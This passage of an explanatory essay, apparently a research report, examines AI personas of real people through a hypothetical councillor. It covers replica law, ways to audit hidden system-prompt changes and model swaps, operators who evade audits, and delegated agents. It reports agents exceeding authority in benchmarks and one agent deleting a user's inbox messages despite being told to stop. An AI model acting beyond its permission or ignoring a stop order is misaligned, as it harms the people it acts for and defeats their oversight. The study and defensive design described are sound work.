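| Contract with the subject | Whatever the parties agree | Yes, if it restricts views, but it binds only the parties |
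| California's replica laws | Contract terms and consent to likeness | No |
| New York's synthetic performer rule | Labels in advertising | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Labels and disclosure | No |
| GDPR | Personal data | Possibly, through correction |
| Proposed NO FAKES Act | Consent to voice and visual likeness | Probably not, if the licence covers the use |

### The NO FAKES bill

The bill in the last row, the main proposal for a federal right in the United States, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that its supporters include Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms. On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn, one of its co-sponsors, asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous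 consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), so the bill did not pass.

The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness. The replica must appear in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. The bill would therefore not cover Lind's text persona, even if the persona copied her vocabulary perfectly, but it would probably cover a voice or video version.

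A licence from a living adult could last up to ten years. It would have to be in writing, signed by that person, and include a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". But if Lind licensed her voice for answering questions on council business, a false answer about the congestion charge might well count as an authorised use, so she would need to write limits on the opinions the persona could express into the licence herself. The ten-year limit and the requirement for a specific description wouldn't apply where a union agreement already covered digital replicas.

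The bill's expiry rule suits films better than personas. A replica in a recording or transmission made under a licence could remain in use, on the licence's terms, after the licence ended, so a studio could keep showing a finished film. It is less clear whether an operator could keep generating new answers. Each answer would be a new recording or transmission, so the bill probably would not allow this, but Lind would be wise to rule it out in her contract.

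Liability would fall on people who knowingly make unauthorised replicas available to the public, and on products designed mainly to replicate particular people without permission. A supplier of a general-purpose model would usually not be liable. Some platforms would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice and block later uploads with the same digital fingerprint. This could stop copies of a fake video but would do little about a live persona, which composes something new for each user and so never produces the same file twice.

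After a person's death, the right would pass to heirs or whoever else acquired it, initially for ten years. They could renew it in five-year periods, up to 70 years, if they kept using the likeness publicly. These terms would not require heirs to respect the dead person's opinions. For example, an estate could authorise a weapons manufacturer to use a replica of a lifelong pacifist's voice.

The bill treats the right as property that a living person can license but not sell outright. Bonagiri and colleagues think ownership is the wrong model for a digital twin, whether the owner is the subject or the company. They would give the subject rights to inspect, correct, suspend and retire the twin. Those rights would help Lind more than a property licence if her persona expressed an opinion she does not hold, because the licence settles who may use her voice but gives her no routine way to correct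 what the persona says.

### Parody and criticism

Some personas are meant to say things their subjects would reject. A satirist might mock Mara Lind's support for denser housing by building a persona of her that promises a tower block on every playground. Nobody needs to keep this persona from diverging from Lind's real views. If the satirist needed her consent, she could veto jokes about her own policies.

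Critics may also need accurate personas that the subject hasn't approved. A local newspaper could build one from Lind's votes so that residents could compare her record with her election leaflets, and she might refuse permission because the persona was accurate.

The Senate bill exempts news, documentary and biographical uses, as well as commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, but the exemptions don't cover sexually explicit depictions. Cruz still worried that the bill could apply to satire from sites such as The Onion, or to the sort of AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of replicas.

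The objection is strongest where platforms have to act quickly. A platform can protect itself from liability by removing a clip after a complaint, without having to judge whether it is genuine satire. Many would do so, and the joke might be stale before anyone decided it was lawful. Most satirists won't go to court, where the exclusions would help them.

For political speech, a narrower rule seems better than a general requirement of consent. Nobody should present a persona as authorised when it isn't, or run an authorised one outside the subject's permission. This rule would allow the satirist and the newspaper to run their personas if they labelled them clearly, though someone could still cut the label off a clip. It would also prohibit an operator from slipping a false opinion into Lind's official persona. It would not protect Vanniall, because the fan who rehearses with an imitation of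 her already knows she never authorised it. Sexual personas of real people therefore need a separate rule requiring consent.

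## How can the subject find out what the operator is running?

Suppose an outside company runs Mara Lind's persona for her office. Lind can type a question and read the answer, as any resident can, but she usually can't see the system prompt, the documents the software searches or the model's parameters. If her contract bars the company from giving the persona new opinions, she has to judge from the answers whether the company is complying.

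An operator could soften Lind's opposition to the congestion charge by adding one line to the system prompt, such as an instruction to present her as open-minded on transport. Before the change, the persona told residents that she opposed the charge and had voted against it. Afterward, it tells them that she voted against an earlier proposal and is watching other cities with interest. A resident who reads the new answer has no earlier one to compare it with, and it sounds like something a councillor would say. Lind may not notice either, since she has little reason to ask her own persona about the charge.

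Unannounced changes of this sort have happened on a large scale. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt on the social network X on three occasions in 2025. Company representatives blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the third. One change was obvious to users because Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about other things. Even then, *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) notes, xAI never published the prompt responsible.

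### Asking questions with known answers

The most direct check is to ask the persona about things Lind has already settled. Her office could list 50 confirmed positions, with their conditions and dates, and keep the list from the operator. It would then write several versions of a question about each position, some neutral and some that press the persona, for instance by claiming that Lind changed her mind last month. Volunteers would ask them from ordinary accounts, starting a new conversation each time. The office should repeat the exercise after every update it hears about, and at random times in case it misses some.

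The number of questions depends on how rare a fault the office wants to find. If 1% of answers are faulty, each answer has a 99% chance of being sound, and *n* independent answers have a 0.99ⁿ chance of all being sound. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, the office needs 0.99ⁿ to be 0.05 or less:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So it needs 299 questions.

| Share of answers that are faulty | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
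|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 299 answers are sound, the office can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%, but a persona that makes 1,000 statements a day could still make several false ones. The people or software marking the answers will also miss some faults. If they detect only 80%, the office needs 373 questions instead of 299 for the same confidence.

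The calculation also assumes the audit questions resemble the ones residents ask. Suppose the office spreads 300 questions evenly over its 50 positions, so six concern the congestion charge. If the added instruction distorts one in ten answers about the charge, those six questions have only a 47% chance of revealing it. The office would need 29 questions about the charge to have a 95% chance.

Volunteers can miss a fault that affects only one audience. If the persona softens Lind's position only for people who say they own a shop, and none of the volunteers says so, they won't find the fault however many questions they ask. The office should therefore have its volunteers pose as different sorts of resident, and ask more about topics on which somebody would gain from a false answer.

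### Comparing new answers with old ones

A volunteer with a list of positions might mark "She voted against an earlier proposal" as correct because it is true. Kröger and Barkett tested other researchers' method for detecting a change in the answers as a whole.

The auditor asks a set of open questions several times each, stores the answers as a baseline, and later asks the same questions again. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the batches many times. If the real batches are less alike than almost all the shuffled ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and something has probably changed.

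Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, adding a religious or political slant to the system prompt. In the political tests, the prompt gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief. The auditor's questions didn't mention the theory either. Across all the experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 slanted prompts and raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed.

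This is the published test closest to Lind's problem, and its results are encouraging, but most of the prompts tested were short and artificial. The test can also only detect a change. If the operator added the instruction before the office collected its baseline, both batches contain the slant and the test finds nothing. The office therefore needs to collect its baseline while it can vouch for the prompt.

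The method is also so sensitive that correcting a typing error in the system prompt can trigger an alarm. Even with no change, a weekly test with the usual 5% threshold would raise two or three false alarms a year. After an alarm, the office should run its full set of questions and ask the operator what changed before accusing anyone.

Constant monitoring can be very cheap if the service reveals the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first word fragment of the reply. The monitoring cost about $0.14 a year per service and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details.

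Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace provided these probabilities, and a public chat page normally provides none. Lind could ask for the probabilities in her contract. Even with them, she couldn't use the method to tell whether the operator had rewritten her transport policy or installed new graphics cards. Chauvin and colleagues also measured the method's accuracy on altered models, not on altered system prompts.

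### Detecting a different model

An operator can also keep the approved prompt and move the persona to a cheaper model. Lind could then learn little from her earlier tests, because models differ greatly in how easily users can manipulate them.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the advertised model. They gave both the same 25 or so prompts, collected about ten answers to each, and counted how often two answers had the same text in the same position. The test flags the service if answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source. In simulations with compressed or watermarked models, it had a median detection rate of 77.4%. The researchers also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Each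 audit cost less than a dollar.

Outright substitution seems common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 model services from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Two services sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. To check how reliable such results are, the researchers built six services, three running the advertised model and three running a substitute. The identity test wrongly flagged 3% of cases with the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%.

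Passing an identity test doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, yet they scored about 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

A persona is harder to test because it always runs with a system prompt, and the trusted copy may not have the same one. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt on five models, using a blank space, a short greeting-style line and a longer customer-service prompt. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five where the prompt was just a blank space. The test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) was wrong in eight of the 15.

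Wang and colleagues' own test identifies a model by the tools it picks, not by what it writes. The test offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records its choice. These choices differed enough between models for the test to tell apart all 630 pairs. It was wrong in only one of the 15 cases with a changed prompt. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, reports similar accuracy, with all 155 substitutions detected and no false alarms in 16 controls.

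A test that is robust to changes in the system prompt will also miss the line that softens Lind's opposition to the charge. She would need a test like Wang and colleagues' to check whether the model is the one she approved, and one like Kröger and Barkett's to check whether its answers have shifted.

### Proof from secure hardware

All these tests infer what the operator is running from the model's output. *Attestation* gives more direct evidence. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the server's owner can't alter. As the program loads, the hardware computes the program's digital fingerprint and signs it with a key that only the hardware holds. Lind's office can compute the fingerprint of the version it approved. If the fingerprints match and the signature is valid, the server loaded that version.

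Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built this for chat agents on Amazon's servers, to prove that a particular safety filter had checked each reply. They tried altering the filter, the signed statement and the reply, and the verification detected all 210 attempts. Replies took 34% longer on average. The server cost about $0.19 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one.

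Running the model itself in secure hardware adds overhead, and the amount depends on the equipment. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a graphics card that supports secure execution and measured a loss of less than 3% in total output when 64 requests arrived at once. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary processors, which cost about 22 times as much as normal inference on a graphics card. Purely mathematical proofs can also show that a model ran correctly. They used to be far too slow for large models, but *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports adding less than 1% to the running time of LLaMA 2.

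An attestation can verify only what the fingerprint covers. Jin and colleagues left the developer's agent, including its system prompt, out of the fingerprint so that developers could keep it secret. With that design, a resident could verify that the filter ran and still not know that the operator had instructed the persona, in the hidden prompt, to back the congestion charge. Lind would need the fingerprint to include the system prompt, the software that searches her record and the check on her permission. Jin and colleagues' agent also sent its questions to GPT-5.1 over the internet, and the attestation couldn't cover what happened there. An operator who rents a closed model would need a similar proof from the supplier.

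Even a complete attestation shows only which instructions ran. If the approved prompt omits Lind's conditions on housing, the signature will still be valid, but residents will hear her policy without those conditions. Somebody has to read the prompt and test the persona, and the attestation then shows that residents are getting the version that person tested.

Schnabl and colleagues combine the two steps. The auditor loads secret questions into the sealed area, and the operator loads a secret model. The hardware runs the test and releases only the score, which goes into a public log. Later answers can carry proof that they came from the same model. The operator then couldn't study Lind's questions in advance or prepare a well-behaved persona for the auditor alone, provided the fingerprint again included the prompt. Everyone still has to trust the hardware's maker, and Schnabl and colleagues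 cite several published attacks on such hardware.

### Published prompts

A simpler option is for the operator to publish the system prompt, as xAI has done for Grok 4. A journalist or rival councillor could then look for the line about open-mindedness without special equipment. But publication proves only what the operator says it is running. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, likewise give no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches.

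Publishing the full prompt may also reveal things Lind would rather keep private, such as an instruction to avoid a subject until after a council vote, and would show manipulators which rules they have to get round. The operator could instead give her the text and publish only its fingerprint. Residents would see when the prompt changed, and Lind could check that the fingerprint matched the text she had approved. With attestation, she could also check that the server was using that text.

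### Conversation logs

Only a record of real conversations can show what the shopkeepers heard. If Lind's office drew 299 answers at random from that record, the sample would reflect the questions residents actually ask and how they describe themselves. A fault aimed at shopkeepers would appear about as often in the sample as in the record, so the office would need a larger sample to find a very rare one.

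The operator keeps the log, so it could edit or delete embarrassing answers. An append-only log, like the one Alpay and Alpay propose for a personal archive, would expose such changes if it held a fingerprint of each exchange and the operator sent Lind the log's latest summary every day. The operator could still never log a conversation in the first place, but a resident with a signed receipt for it could prove it was missing.

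Storing this text costs little, but the loss of privacy could be serious. Residents may tell a councillor's persona about their debts, a neighbour's behaviour or how they vote, and they may not expect Lind's staff to read these messages. Caryn Marjorie learned from chat logs what her persona was doing, and those logs also contained her fans' sexual fantasies.

Lind's office doesn't need to know who asked. The operator could remove names and addresses, give an independent auditor a random sample, and delete the text after a few months while keeping the fingerprints. It should add a random number to each exchange before computing its fingerprint, since otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint. But removing personal details can remove the evidence. If the persona gives shopkeepers a different answer, the auditor has to know that the user mentioned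 a shop.

### Operators who avoid detection

An operator who recognises the auditor can behave well for as long as the audit lasts. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming questions with known tests and send the matches to the genuine model. The operator of a persona might only need to recognise the email addresses of Lind's staff.

Fresh, private questions make this harder. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one's choices on 48 of their test questions. The copy passed on those questions but failed on 12 it hadn't seen. Mixing models is harder to detect. When the genuine GPT-4o handled half of the requests and a cheaper model handled the rest, the same test did not detect the substitution. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Gao and colleagues' test did not detect a provider that used a compressed model for only one request in five. Similarly,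 an operator could give the softened answer to one resident in 20 and leave the rest of the persona's answers alone.

Copies are a further problem because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can run it in many places at once. An attestation from the official server does not cover an unofficial one with the same voice and a different prompt. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent with a fingerprint of its model and a record of its normal behaviour, so that a secret swap would produce a mismatch. This could expose changes to a registered persona, but someone running a pirated copy of the Lind persona has no reason to register it. Lind can tell residents where to find the official version and how to verify it, though few are likely to check.

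Most subjects will never run such tests. Computing costs are small, but somebody has to write the questions, read hundreds of answers and understand what a failed test means. A councillor with staff might manage this once a month. Vanniall had to test Muse herself, and a former employee whose company still runs a persona of him may not know that it exists. The dead depend on relatives, who are sometimes the operators. A performers' union or an election watchdog could run the same tests for many people and keep the questions secret, and a subject with enough bargaining power could make the operator pay for the tests.

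## What changes when the persona acts for its subject?

A persona that only talks can mislead people about its subject. If Mara Lind's office also connects her persona to her email, her calendar and a payment card, the persona can make promises, accept invitations and spend money in her name. Developers call a system that takes such actions an *agent*. Lind's permission for the persona to speak does not cover these actions.

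Most personas still mainly talk. The Straits Times reports that the chief marketing officer of the storage company Wasabi recently presented at a board meeting through a video of his avatar. An agent could try to answer the board's questions and vote on a budget, which a video can't do.

### Why a correct guess gives no authority

Suppose the persona tells a resident that Lind will vote for a housing association's application. Her office can publish a correction, and the resident has probably lost little. But if the persona emails the same promise to the association, it may sign a contract with a builder that afternoon. A correction the next morning won't cancel the contract, and Lind will face pressure to keep a promise she never made. Some promises might even be legally binding on her. A human representative can sometimes bind a person just by appearing to have authority, though it is less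 clear how far this applies to an AI agent.

The persona may also be right about what Lind wants and still have no authority to act. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, imagine a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some of them itself. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. The researchers cite a standard American definition of agency, in which the agent acts on a principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control".

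A more faithful persona would guess Lind's wishes better, but it would not give her more control. She may intend to vote for the application but keep quiet about it until the association agrees to more flats with below-market rents. If the persona promised her vote early, she would lose that bargaining power.

### How often agents go too far

Zhang and colleagues expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into AuthorizationBench, a test with 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but the agent must not post there from the user's account. The test environment does not block the forbidden action, so the agent has to hold back on its own.

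The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst.

| Comparison | Share of runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
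| Agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Ordinary pressure caused more trouble than malicious instructions, so a filter that looks for hostile commands would miss much of the problem. The overall rate doesn't predict how often agents would overstep in everyday use, because the researchers designed the tasks to pressure them into it, and 242 of the 286 tasks are synthetic variations on the real cases. The test may also have missed some violations, since it counted only the forbidden actions that its designers had listed in advance.

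Asking a persona what it would do can mislead an operator about the risk of letting it act. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), ten models judged 48 proposed actions, then received the same scenarios as tasks to carry out. Every model chose to ask the user less often when doing the task than when judging it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The models' judgments also hardly depended on whether other people would see the result, although such visibility matters a great deal to a politician.

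The three models that Pochampally tested did much better with written rules, following a policy with 97.3% to 100% accuracy when it stated exactly when to act and when to ask. Lind's office should therefore write "never promise a vote" rather than "use good judgement about commitments". But the test cases were short and mostly artificial, so they don't show whether a model would still follow the rule after twenty messages of argument.

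### Does persuasion change what an agent does?

Users can talk a persona into a different opinion, which may or may not affect its actions. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether arguments about one subject alter an agent's later work on another, an effect they call *persuasion propagation*. An agent first heard an argument about, say, university tenure or the colonisation of Mars, then researched an unrelated topic on the web and wrote a report. For comparison, other agents had a neutral conversation of the same length, or none.

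| Average per research task | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Different pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Different websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The agents took 56% longer after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. But they visited about as many websites as agents that had no prior conversation, so the neutral conversation may account for part of the gap. The extra activity appeared whether or not the agent had changed its stated view, and the most easily persuaded agents did not reliably change their behaviour most.

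Writing a belief directly into the prompt had a clearer effect. Agents told just before the task that they held a view made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for agents told that they rejected it and 4.3 for agents given a neutral text. The first group also visited fewer pages, though not clearly fewer websites.

These results are a weak guide to how a current persona would behave. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that made a lasting change to its stated view in about half of the trials even when nobody used a persuasive tactic. The agents researched only five topics and visited about two websites per task on average, although their instructions required at least five. Jeong and colleagues counted searches and pages, and no agent bought, signed or promised anything.

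Still, the experiment gives Lind's office a reason to test what the persona does as well as what it says. After a long argument with a resident, the persona might still state her position on the congestion charge correctly but prepare a less thorough briefing on it. Starting each task in a new session, without the resident's conversation, would remove this influence with little downside.

### What managers and workers expect

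Workplaces may be among the first to use such agents widely. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about AI clones of managers. Many participants hoped a clone would approve invoices, expense claims, leave and timesheets. One manager described suitable tasks as "high-frequency, low-risk, and rule-based".

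Both managers and workers worried about blame. One manager imagined coming back to find that he had "carried a lot of blame" for things his agent had said. A worker expected to be blamed herself if she revised her work on the clone's advice and it turned out badly. Another manager feared that even a small misreading by the clone could lead to wasted meetings and a complete change of course if the real manager later overruled it. Some workers said they wouldn't know whether a message came from their manager or the software.

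In one participant's story, a worker manipulates his AI boss, "Georgebot". He figures out what it is trying to achieve, uses this to win a bigger budget for his team, and moves on to another company to do it again. As with Sarah Baldeo's AI double, a more accurate copy would not prevent the manipulation.

The participants only imagined these clones and did not work with them, so the study shows what people fear, not how often those fears come true. Their proposals are still practical. One manager wanted her clone to answer her team only within "pre-approved decision bands" and to alert her to anything outside them. A worker wanted a human to review every decision on hiring, firing or promotion.

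### A petition that closes at midnight

Suppose a resident wants Lind to sign a petition for new flats beside the railway station, a quarter of them with below-market rents. The plan meets both of her conditions, so the persona could reasonably predict that she likes it. The resident says the petition closes at midnight, her party leader has signed, and she promised him her signature on Saturday. But the council will soon vote on the flats, and a councillor who has signed the petition may appear to have decided before hearing the objections.

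The persona should not have Lind's password, because the petition site could not then tell it from her. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the standards body OpenID Foundation, recommends a digital credential that names both the person and the agent acting for them. The site could then check the three things listed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025): that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents, and whether that person has permitted this action. If the credential allows the persona to read petitions but not sign them, the site refuses the signature even if the resident has persuaded the persona to sign.

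The credential should expire quickly, since South warns that a cancellation may take time to reach every service. It can also limit the number of uses, so that a persona that has gone wrong can send only five emails, for example, before somebody stops it. When the persona hands part of a task to another agent, it should pass on a narrower credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that a holder can narrow but not widen. It also describes systems in which separate software keeps the real credentials so that the agent never sees them.

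These protections work only if the site cooperates. An agent that clicks through web pages in Lind's own browser looks like Lind to the site, so her office must also keep it out of any browser where she has logged in.

Access to her files needs the same care, because the persona can open files that the residents using it are not entitled to see. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested 11 model configurations in this position and found that most violations came from opening sensitive information before finding out whether the requester was entitled to it. A persona negotiating with the housing association should not have access to the text in which Lind says she would accept flats further from the station.

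The software must also decide whose words can trigger an action. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that traces each instruction to its origin and, in its strictest mode, blocks any that came from untrusted text. That mode would block both the resident's "sign it now" and a command hidden on the petition page. Labeling the text as untrusted inside the prompt offers weaker protection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that such labels and warnings create no hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem.

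A total block would also stop residents from booking appointments, so Lind's office needs a list of actions that anyone may request. The resident's story about Saturday isn't an instruction. The software should look for Lind's agreement only in the policy she has signed, where his story can't appear.

That policy can set a limit for each kind of action:

| Action | What the persona may do |
|---|---|
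| Book a resident into Lind's weekly advice session | Act alone, with her office able to cancel |
| Send a routine letter | Send it after an hour, during which her office can stop it |
| Buy office supplies | Spend up to £50 per purchase and £200 per month |
| Sign a petition | Ask Lind first |
| Cast or promise a vote | Never |

The monthly limit matters because ten purchases of £50 would each pass the single-purchase limit but together cost £500. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking both kinds of limit before issuing a single-use credential. For larger purchases, South describes a Google protocol in which the buyer signs a statement of what the agent should look for, then approves the exact basket.

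Ordinary software should enforce the table, because a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. *SudoBench* (2026) also supports using software outside the model to enforce every refusal that a program can check.

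Limits on single actions can miss the combined effect of several. The persona might send the petition's organisers Lind's biography, then her photograph, then confirm that she is free on the evening of their launch. Each step is harmless alone, but the programme will present her as a supporter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Lind's office would have to keep a record of what the persona has done for each group and set rules for combinations of actions.

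Under the table's rule, the persona now sends a request to Lind's phone, outside the conversation with the resident. The request should show the petition's full text, who asked, that her name will be public, and whether she can withdraw it. Her approval should cover only that text, so the organisers can't change the wording afterwards. If she doesn't answer by midnight, the persona doesn't sign.

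Even after she approves, the persona may grant more permission on the form than she intended. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Authority Drift*, tested three agents on web forms designed to encourage them to grant more permission than a task needed. The agents completed 98% to 100% of the tasks but granted only the necessary permission in 12% to 40%. On the petition site, a ticked box might let the campaign use Lind's name in its advertisements. The request on her phone should therefore list every box.

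Withdrawing the signature later would only partly fix the problem, since the organisers may already have sent her name to a newspaper. The one-hour delay on letters works better because it lets her office act before anyone outside has seen them.

### The cost of asking

If the persona made 60 requests a day and Lind spent 30 seconds on each, she would lose half an hour and would probably start approving them without reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working, so the persona shouldn't treat Lind's last twenty approvals as standing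 permission.

Yan tested three ways of supervising an agent with 113 people who had no professional software background. They oversaw a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and about 40% of the excessive actions went through. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions, and about 46% of the excessive ones went through. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. It averaged 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the excessive actions went through.

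The standing rules failed mostly because people rarely used them to make decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133. The participants had nothing of their own at stake, so Lind might be more careful with her own name. The three designs also differed in several ways, but the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts won't by itself make people read them.

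It also weakens the case for relying on an agent that asks first. The simulated user in AuthorizationBench refused every proposal that went beyond the instructions, which real people evidently don't do. A "never" rule protects Lind even when she is tired or in a hurry. She can sign a petition herself in a minute, so her office would lose very little by moving petitions from "ask" to "never".
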